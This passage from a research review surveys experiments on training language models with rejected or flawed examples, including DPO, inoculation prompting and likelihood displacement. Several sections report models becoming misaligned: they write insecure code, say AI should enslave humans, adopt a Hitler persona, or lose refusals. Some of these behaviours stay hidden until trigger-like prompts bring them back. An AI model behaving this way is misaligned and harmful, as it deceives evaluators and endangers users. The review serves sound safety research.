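Training the model to imitate the weak answers lowered its score by almost eight points, but training it to prefer the same answers to even weaker ones raised its score slightly. The reversed pairs in the last row are an important control. Reversing the order turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7, so the gain depended on which answer was preferred, not just on DPO training with these texts. These differences are small, and Geng and colleagues picked the best of several training settings. In the second experiment, they picked the settings using only GSM8K, so the other seven tests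 were a fair check.

The gains were much larger for a model without earlier preference training. Tülu 3 is an open recipe for training a model after pretraining. Its developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Many of the responses came from models with about 70 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept nearly all the prompts but used Qwen2.5 3B for every chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B for every rejected one, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average on eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 pairs.

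The 0.4-point lead is best read as a tie, because almost all of it comes from AlpacaEval and both teams chose the best of several runs with different random seeds. A tie is still impressive for data that cost so little. Olmo 3, a later family of open models, also used the method.

Although Qwen2.5 3B counts as a "weak" model here and had about the same average score as the student, it scored 63.1 on MATH, where the student scored 31.2. It was ahead of the student on all three benchmarks where the student gained most, AlpacaEval, MATH and TruthfulQA, which made up about two-thirds of the student's total improvement. Part of that improvement could have come from learning from a teacher that was better at those tasks.

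Other pairs give clearer evidence. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the student's 76.0, but training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers to a 1B model's raised the student's score to 81.5. Pairs from Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.5B raised the student's overall average by 2.1 points, even though the better of those two models averaged 11.4 points less than the student.

### From six headings to eighty-one

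To see what a model learns from a difference in quality, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. They added the request "Include bolded sections in your response" to ordinary prompts, had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of headings, and used a program to check the count. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings it wrote for new prompts.

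| Training | Headings per answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with nine | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two | 2.9 |
| DPO, three over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three over three | 6.1 |

The model normally wrote about six headings per answer, so SFT on answers with three reduced the number. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the number almost fourteenfold, although no answer in the training data had more than three. In a published example, the trained model puts nearly every word in bold, including "the" and "of". Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the difference in headings within each pair must have caused the increase.

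A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the number of headings in the original model's answers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with a mean of 5.9. Suppose also that training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor r for each heading in it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The new counts also follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 5.9 × r. This mean is 81 when r is about 14 and 1.1 when r is about 0.19. Every pair that favours three headings over two pushes r upwards, and nothing in the data pushes it down because answers with 10 or 80 headings never appear.

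DPO's push weakens during training, but here it weakened far too late. The result may also be more extreme than a typical run would produce. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings based on results on held-out prompts, which in this experiment presumably meant choosing the settings that produced the most headings.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that discarded work will teach a model to judge quality. An editor who prefers three headings to two probably thinks the third one helped, but would not want eighty. The model learned to add headings but not when to stop. To learn that, it would need pairs in which the rejected answer has more headings. A real editor's discards might well provide some, because editors cut headings as well as add them.

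A similar problem may have affected safety. After Tülu-3-8B-SFT was trained on the Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B pairs, its score for resisting one family of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules) fell from 87.7 to 62.3. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the preferred responses came from the 3B model, which is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. But the score also fell, to 73.0, after training on the Llama pairs, even though the Llama 3B model is more resistant than the 1B. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 68.7. The prompts that all three datasets share are therefore a likelier cause of much of the decline, though the Qwen pairs may have made it worse.

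### Chosen quality or the size of the gap?

Geng and colleagues also measured how the size of the gap affects learning. They made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The student improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, and wider gaps brought no further benefit. The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to roughly the student's own level but made little difference above it.

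The starting model can't explain why Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Geng and colleagues, because both teams used Tülu-3-8B-SFT for their main experiments. But Geng and colleagues' first experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which had already had preference training, and this helps explain why the gains in those experiments were so small.

The strength of the chosen responses explains more. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best responses nearly tripled the student's AlpacaEval score, so those responses must have been well above the student's level. A model can improve a great deal by imitating them, which leaves less to gain from the rejected half. SFT on Geng and colleagues' weak responses made Llama 3.1 8B worse, so any improvement had to come from the comparison between chosen and rejected responses.

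The gaps between chosen and rejected responses differ too. On UltraFeedback, the smallest gap in Pan and colleagues' runs with the best chosen responses was 2.3 reward points, which on the usual scale means about a 91% chance that a person would prefer the chosen response. These runs may all have been in the range where, according to Geng and colleagues, a wider gap no longer helps. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), using subsets of 5,000 examples, found that models do learn more slowly and less well from pairs with small gaps under ordinary DPO.

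The choice of measure matters as well. Pan and colleagues' main result is on AlpacaEval, which is one of the eleven tests in Geng and colleagues' average. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, higher-quality chosen responses helped much more on AlpacaEval than on the other tests.

One disagreement remains, because Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval results kept improving as the chosen responses got better, with no sign of a threshold. Perhaps their lower tiers were below the student's own level, which they could check by scoring the student's answers with the same reward model. But Geng and colleagues reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval with chosen responses from a 3B model, almost the same as Pan and colleagues' 36.5 with the best available responses. The teams used different prompts and settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the similar scores make it hard to argue that a high score requires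 excellent chosen responses.

A gap in quality doesn't guarantee improvement either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of answers from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a model trained to answer questions by searching. Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts, fell by 1.3 points. In every family of models tested, the larger model's answers were right more often, but in most pairs both answers were wrong, and model size is then a poor guide to which is better.

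### The role of AI judges

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a reward model decided which responses were best, and another AI judge scored the trained student on AlpacaEval. If both favor a certain style, responses in that style will be rated higher, and so will a student that imitates them, whether or not people would agree. This would make the quality of the chosen responses look more important on AlpacaEval than on tests with fixed answers, which is the pattern in the UltraFeedback results.

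Pan and colleagues defend the reward model on practical grounds. Its rankings differed from a language model's on 10,000 prompts, and training on the reward model's choices gave better results. This supports using the reward model but doesn't show that its scores match human judgment.

Geng and colleagues' first experiment also relied on a judge, because its labels came from GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. Their Tülu experiments used no judge and always treated the larger model's response as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with that rule in 80.5% of the Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B pairs. The student learned about equally well when they relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences. Its overall average was slightly lower, at 62.9, and its AlpacaEval answers were about 200 characters longer, possibly because GPT-4o prefers longer answers.

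### Whose failures make the best rejects?

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided AI judges by using programming problems with automatic tests. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first by SFT on working programs from GPT-4o and then by DPO on 24,248 new problems. In each DPO pair, the chosen program came from GPT-4o and passed the tests, while the rejected program failed at least one test. For each model size, they varied only the source of the rejected programs.

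In these experiments, failures from smaller models worked better than the student's own in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model. Developers often use the student's own failures, on the theory that it should learn from its own mistakes. For the 14B student, Cai and colleagues gradually replaced failures from a model of its own size with failures from a 1B Llama model. The student's success rate rose from 59.7% with no Llama failures to 63.3% with only Llama failures. Failures from smaller models also worked better in similar comparisons in mathematics, and smaller models are cheaper to run.

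This is a larger effect than Pan and colleagues' conclusion suggests, given that the chosen programs were identical. It fits Geng and colleagues' results better, assuming that a small model's failures are further from a working program. The proposed explanation is that a student's own failures often share most of their code with a correct solution, so lowering their probability leaves less useful contrast. When Cai and colleagues selected failures to which the student assigned low probability, results improved for every source. With a 1.5B model's failures, for example, the success rate was 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for failures to which the student assigned high probability.

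One result from Pan and colleagues seems to point the other way. When they replaced 10% of their pairs with ones that included the best of the student's eight attempts, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. But under their procedure, an attempt that scored higher than the existing chosen response replaced it. These attempts may therefore have helped by improving the chosen half.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the student learns from the specific mistake in each rejected program. They assigned rejected programs to the wrong problems, and then also shuffled the code's words and symbols. Both kinds of reject worked better than gibberish of the same length, which added little beyond the effect of further training on the chosen programs. Some of the benefit therefore comes from contrast with program-like text in general, and a student can gain from this contrast without learning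 why any given program fails.

### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed the question of judgment more directly in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems, all written by a smaller model in the same family. In one condition, the chosen solution was right and the rejected one was wrong. In the others, both were right, both were wrong, or the wrong solution was chosen over the right one.

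All four versions improved the student. Its average mathematics score rose from about 71.1 to 73.0 after it learned to prefer right solutions to wrong ones, and to 71.9 after it trained on pairs in which both solutions were wrong. Even learning to prefer wrong solutions to right ones raised the score to between 71.9 and 73.0.

This result is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' finding that reversed pairs made their student worse. It is also mathematically odd, because swapping the two halves of a pair exactly reverses the DPO update at the start of training, so a first step that helps in one order should hurt in the other. Both orders could still help if the benefit came from later steps, or if the conditions used different solutions. Differences of one or two points could also be partly chance. Training on the same pairs with the preferred half chosen at random would show how much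 of the improvement did not depend on the preferences.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the student learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. They had another language model rate the solutions on qualities such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most in a given quality could match or beat training on all 16,500, and step-by-step coherence was the most consistently useful quality for selecting pairs. They also tried taking the chosen solutions from increasingly capable models while keeping the rejected ones from a 3B model. This made little difference in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and programming. The experiment can't determine whether the improvement came from better chosen solutions or from the wider gap between chosen and rejected ones, because both increased together.

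Better reasoning could plausibly explain most of these results, but it doesn't easily explain the reversed pairs. Wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so a student that learned to prefer them should have got worse. Lee and colleagues could check this by comparing the judge's ratings of the chosen and rejected solutions in that condition.

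## Experiments on whether flaws carry over

A model can score higher after training on discarded material and still pick up its faults, such as insecure code or toxic language. Faults usually carry over when a model imitates flawed material, even if the text includes a warning. Asking for the fault in the training prompt is better at preventing this, but similar prompts can bring the fault back later. Penalizing a fault targets it more directly, but sometimes makes something worse more likely.

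### Warnings written into the material

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on sound code mixed with a small share of code that had security holes. One version of the data presented the flawed code as correct, and another labelled it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Enkhbayar then gave the model ordinary requests, such as writing a database query, that could be fulfilled with safe or unsafe code. Before training, 16.7% of its outputs were vulnerable. The figure rose to 83.3% after training on the flawed code without warnings and to 76.7% with them.

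Enkhbayar does not say how many outputs these percentages come from. All six rates in the study correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so there were probably 30 outputs per condition, or a small multiple of that. With 30, the three results above are 5, 25 and 23 vulnerable outputs. The rise from 5 to 23 is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 25 and 23 could easily be. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The experiment shows that the warnings did not prevent the flaw from carrying over, but they may still have had some effect. The study also has only one author, covers one small model and one kind of flaw, and reports no repeated training runs.

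Every output from the model trained with warnings contained a warning. The model had evidently learned to write the warning along with the bad code.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found something similar with false claims in a much larger model. In *Negation Neglect*, they fine-tuned models on documents that told an invented story while repeatedly warning that it was false. In one story, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They report that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B treated such claims as true 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% afterwards. Models recognised the claims as false when the same documents appeared in a prompt, so they could understand the warnings even though training on them did not have the same effect.

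One likely reason is that a general warning doesn't help the model predict the details. The sentence "this story is false" doesn't make Sheeran's name any more probable, so the model still has to learn the name to predict the text.

Retracted scientific papers are a real case of this kind, since journals usually leave the text in place and add a short notice. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers described rough early tests in which a model, in some cases, repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, although it identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The team dropped the idea because the results were hard to interpret. A model may also have been trained on copies without the notice.

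### Emergent misalignment

A flaw can also spread to tasks unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code that nobody had asked for. The model then produced insecure code 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. It also began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The Decoder reports that about 20% of its answers to neutral, open-ended questions were hostile, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It was strong after training on 6,000 different examples but weak after 500.

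Betley and colleagues ran two controls. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them, for example to show students what vulnerable code looks like. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment. They suggested that a request for teaching material explains the code without implying that its author is malicious.

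This seems to conflict with Enkhbayar's result, because changing the framing made all the difference in Betley and colleagues' experiment but little or none in Enkhbayar's. However, Enkhbayar counted insecure code, while Betley and colleagues' control concerned hostile answers to questions about other subjects.

### Inoculation prompting

Two teams independently developed the idea behind the educational control into a training method, inoculation prompting:

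1. The developer identifies a flaw in the training examples, such as programs that pass a test only because the expected answer is written into them.
2. The developer adds an instruction asking for that flaw to the training prompts and leaves the answers unchanged.
3. The model trains on the altered examples by ordinary SFT.
4. The developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

The method is meant to leave the model little to learn about the flaw. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which deals with flawed preference labels in the training of the open OLMo models, gives a formal account. Let π₀ be the model before training and q(y) the probability of response y according to the training signal. The pressure to learn y is then β log[q(y)/π₀(y)], where β is a scaling factor. Adding a request for the flaw changes this to

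β log[q(y)/π₀(y | request)] = β log[q(y)/π₀(y | neutral)] − β log[π₀(y | request)/π₀(y | neutral)]

Suppose 80% of the training answers to a question contain a hard-coded result. The model would normally write one 2% of the time, but 60% of the time when asked to. With β = 1, the pressure under the normal prompt is log 40, or 3.7. The request accounts for log 30, or 3.4, of that, which leaves 0.3. If the model ignored the request, the pressure would stay at 3.7.

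Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the instruction appeared only with the Spanish ones. The trained model reliably answered in French.

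The next experiments tested emergent misalignment by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. This greatly reduced hostile answers after training on insecure code, and after training on answers that exploited a flawed scoring rule. It also worked for a dataset that had nothing harmful in it but expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on that dataset without the instruction had also caused some misalignment.

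Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether a model could avoid a flaw and still learn a useful skill from the same examples. They tested four cases:

| Flaw in the examples | Skill to learn | Model | Result of inoculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a test's expected answer into the program | Programming | Qwen2 7B | Less cheating, more correct programs |
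| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Judging a review's sentiment | Llama 3 8B | Best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Telling users they are right when they are wrong | Finding greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B | Less false agreement, usually slightly lower accuracy |
| Insulting the other person | Persuasive replies | Qwen2 7B | Less harassment with four of five instructions |

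The programming result is the most relevant to discarded work. All the programs the model was trained on cheated, yet with two of the four instructions it wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the bad examples. Student models that imitated failed attempts at mathematics and software repair also seem to have learned mainly from the sound parts.

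Instructions generally worked better if they drew more of the flaw from the model before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The fifth case was Qwen2 7B on programming, a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, although some still worked. Small changes in wording could greatly weaken the effect. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced false agreement, but telling it to "respond as if" it was correct worked much less well.

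Wichers and colleagues list several other limits in their summary of the work. The developer must know the flaw in advance, but often doesn't with discarded material. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection. Two of the six models became more willing to produce the flaw when a user asked for it.

### Flaws tied to the training prompt

One objection to these results is that a model trained on a flaw only after a particular instruction may learn to reproduce it only after that instruction. A test without the instruction would then miss the flaw.

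Two studies suggest that whether a fixed instruction can hide a flaw in this way depends on its content. Tan and colleagues compared two instructions for the insecure-code data, both describing a model that writes code for users. The one that also said the code often has a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, and the other did not. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, were much less effective than relevant ones.

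Tan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when called Alice and in Spanish when called Bob. Instructions that relied on one of these associations could inoculate the model only after it had learned the association. An instruction therefore seems to work by producing the trait, not just by making the training prompt different. But some of the suppression was indiscriminate, since in GPT-4.1 the instruction about Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals.

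The objection is much stronger as a claim about what remains in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the educational experiment with GPT-4.1. The trained models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the questions resembled the training prompts, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both kinds of questions. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

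They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which the original model did not do. Developers write instructions like that for ordinary products, so the flaw could return without anyone trying to provoke it.

The most extreme result came from 90 examples in which the model answered personal questions with facts from Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, models trained on them claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the format of the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When they then removed it, four of ten models never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so in at most 1% of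 answers. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in many cases. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of prompts triggered the persona.

Training a model on its own answers (on-policy examples) reduced the problem for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions from either its own answers or Qwen3-32B's. When the exact training instruction was present, it gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and 22% after training on Qwen's. Instructions with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

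Later work found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly coined word for a quarantined environment in its training instructions. The misalignment score was 0.21 without any cue and 0.51 with a mention of quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the flaw when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one during training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but the finding would help explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger.

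*Don't Inoculate Everything*, another 2026 paper, tries to narrow the triggers by giving the inoculation instruction only to examples that contain the flaw. Clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and instructions that forbid the flaw. The model thus sees clean answers after prompts that resemble the trigger, which should teach it to tell those prompts from the trigger. The method requires the developer to know which examples are flawed.

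Mixing flawed examples with good ones can hide a flaw in much the same way, even without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when an instruction told it to format its answer like code. With the same instruction, the rate for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%. A developer who adds a modest amount of discarded code to a large, clean dataset could therefore produce a model that does well on standard tests but still gives misaligned answers to prompts that look like code.

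### Does framing stop the flaw or only its spread?

Enkhbayar's warnings and the educational control would not conflict if framing limited what spreads to other behaviour without stopping the model from learning the content. Some of the evidence fits this well. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models gave far fewer hostile answers, but even without the instruction they kept the narrow habit they had been trained on, such as writing insecure code. Inoculation against malice would therefore have done little to help a developer worried about insecure code.

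The distinction doesn't hold in general, though. The model inoculated against Spanish stopped answering in Spanish, even though its training examples were in Spanish. Wichers and colleagues' programming model cheated less on the same kind of task it had learned to cheat on. In both cases, the instruction named the habit itself, whereas the instruction about malice named only the broader trait. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is why the model still wrote insecure code.

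A better explanation is that a model learns less from examples about whatever their framing already makes likely. "You always speak in Spanish" makes Spanish likely, so the examples teach little more about it. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" makes hostility likely but doesn't specify the security holes in a particular program. Similarly, a warning that a story is false doesn't make the story's details likely, so the model can still learn them.

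The position of the framing probably matters as well. An inoculation instruction is part of the prompt, which the model reads but usually does not learn to write. Enkhbayar's warnings were part of the output the model learned to imitate. An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same insecure programs with either a warning or a request, placed in either the prompt or the answer. It would then count both insecure code and hostile answers to other questions.

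This account suggests that labeling a discarded draft in the prompt with a specific flaw, such as "wordy", should work better than a general note that the author rejected it. Even then, the wordiness could return if a user's prompt resembled the label.

### Passwords learned from penalties

Penalising flawed text instead of imitating it may not avoid these problems, because a model can't lower the probability of a specific text without storing some information about it. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether that information could appear in the model's output.

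The texts were passwords of 16 tokens, each chosen from 26 possibilities. Roger trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, in three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO taught it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 particular ones after "regular". Each of these penalised passwords appeared 60 times.
3. SFT taught it to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalties after "regular" continued.

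The other 128 passwords appeared only as penalised examples. If the model had learned nothing about them, it would give each correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. After "reverse", the average probability was about 4.3%, which is 13% higher. The effect was consistent across eight runs and statistically significant.

The increase applies to each token, so over 16 tokens it compounds to a factor of seven. Even then, the model would guess a complete password only about once in 6 × 10²¹ tries. Roger reported the result from the most favourable moment of the third phase, but this choice can't explain the increase, because random passwords showed none on the same measure.

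The effect appeared only when Roger used the two prefixes and froze the second half of the network while the model learned the penalties. Otherwise, the model could store the passwords where it couldn't retrieve them in another context. In some models, the effect also disappeared when Roger held back 25% or more of the penalised passwords from the third phase. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, a blog post about the experiment, Roger expected the freezing to matter less in much larger networks. No direct replication seems to have tested this.

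The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as proof that such leakage is possible. Its third phase explicitly rewarded the model for writing other penalised passwords, which ordinary training on discarded work would not do. Still, the result is a reason not to penalise private material. Roger points out that someone who can read a model's token probabilities might find a secret by looking for abnormally low ones.

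### When preference training makes refusals rarer

Penalties can also do harm through likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes even the chosen response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that the response that becomes more likely instead can be the opposite of the chosen one.

The paper's simplest experiment used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked it to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When the small model OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

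This can happen because the words share parameters. A word's logit is the dot product of two vectors, one for the word and one for the preceding context. Training on the pair moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The subtraction largely cancels out any meaning the two words share.

Suppose that the first number in each word's vector measures how negative the word is and the second how mild it is. (All the numbers here are invented.) The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is then (−0.5, 0.5). A step in that direction has these effects:

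| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 85.0% | 73.8% |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, −0.5) | −1.0 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 | 10.0% | 23.6% |

"No" is now 28 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "Never" is the more negative word, and moving away from it has made the model more positive. Training also changes the word vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" back up, so whether displacement occurs depends on which effect is larger.

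Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A refusal ranked above a compliant answer, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Both models also refused far fewer held-out requests.

The models were already fairly safe at the start, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. In those pairs, the rejected response was a good refusal that the reward model scored slightly lower. Training against these responses made the models less likely to refuse in general. The harm therefore came largely from rejected examples that did not contain the flaw.

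To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S₊ be the sum of the model's internal context vectors at each token of the chosen response, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. If S₊ is (3, 1), a rejected response with S₋ = (3, 2) scores 1, and one with S₋ = (1, 3) scores −4. On two general preference datasets, groups of pairs with higher scores caused more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

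The refusal experiment used a length-adjusted score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also raised refusal rates, but they fell again when more were kept. Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses prevented the drop too, but raised refusals less.

This complicates training on drafts and revisions. The theory of learning from two weak teachers suggested that the best pairs differ in quality and little else, but those pairs are also the most likely to have similar representations in the model. The failure of the edit count is somewhat reassuring because a revision can share most of its words with the draft and still have a low CHES score, though a developer would have to calculate the score to find out.

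Other researchers have continued to study displacement, but none of the follow-up work covered here exactly repeats the refusal experiment. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probability of chosen summaries of Reddit posts in Llama 3 8B Instruct to compare DPO with a variant designed to resist displacement. *Suan* (2026) comes closer, because it used DPO for safety training and tracked the chosen responses in Gemma 2. With β at 0.01, DPO damaged both safety and quality. Across all the models and tests, however, DPO achieved some of the best safety scores, and its main fault was making models refuse too many harmless requests.

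DPO thus doesn't generally make models less safe, and a control experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the models' responses with human-labelled ones from a wide range of models, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rates did not collapse.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data because they assume a model will reproduce the text it is trained on. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that this filtering makes models write less toxic text, but also makes them worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether that lost knowledge would be useful later in training.

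Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share was 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25%, and they trained each version twice. The posts had no labels or penalties, so the model learned to imitate them. The researchers then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. One of these, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text as the model writes.

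The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one set of prompts, ToxiGen. It also gives prediction loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

| Later treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
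| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The flaw carried over, since without treatment the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean data. But after each treatment, it was the less toxic of the two. Weak steering gave the clearest benefit, reducing its toxicity much more than the clean model's for almost the same loss. SFT made little difference.

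With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data. It rose above that share, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest with 15% 4chan data, where it was 26.9, and rose to 29.3 with 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. They included 25% only to make sure they had passed the best point.

Their explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were about one percentage point better on average at recognising toxic text in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one.

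The 10% model's advantage under steering was less clear on Real Toxicity Prompts, the other set of prompts. Medium steering of the 10% model gave a toxicity of 14.3 with a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 with a loss of 2.88, so the two models were about equally toxic at a similar loss. The 10% model's advantage after DPO was larger on these prompts, with a toxicity of 13.0 compared with 29.7 for the clean model.

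The result may not extend to discarded work in general. Toxicity is easy to recognise and has a direction that a developer can steer away from, but neither may be true of a weak argument or a dull scene. It is also unclear how completely the treatments removed the flaw. When Li and colleagues tried 200 adversarial prompts on the strongly steered models, 38.5% succeeded against the 10% model and 46% against the clean one. This difference of 15 attacks could be due to chance. A more demanding test would use prompts that look like 4chan threads, since prompts resembling the training data brought flaws back in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

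## Tests of whether models learn to judge quality

Removing a known flaw takes less judgement than choosing between two pieces of work without obvious flaws. Training on wrong answers can make a model much better at recognising them, but there is weaker evidence that training on rejected work teaches it to rank acceptable pieces. Reward models can learn to predict which stories readers prefer, but several do little better than guessing on creative writing once the obvious errors are removed.

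### Three abilities that can come apart

Suppose snow stopped the trains. A model that recognises errors rejects "The trains stopped because of a strike." A model that can rank acceptable work ranks "The trains stopped because of snow" above "The reason why the trains stopped is because there was snow", although both are true. A model that produces better work writes the shorter sentence itself.

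Recognising errors doesn't help with the ranking, because an error detector passes both true sentences and leaves the choice to chance.

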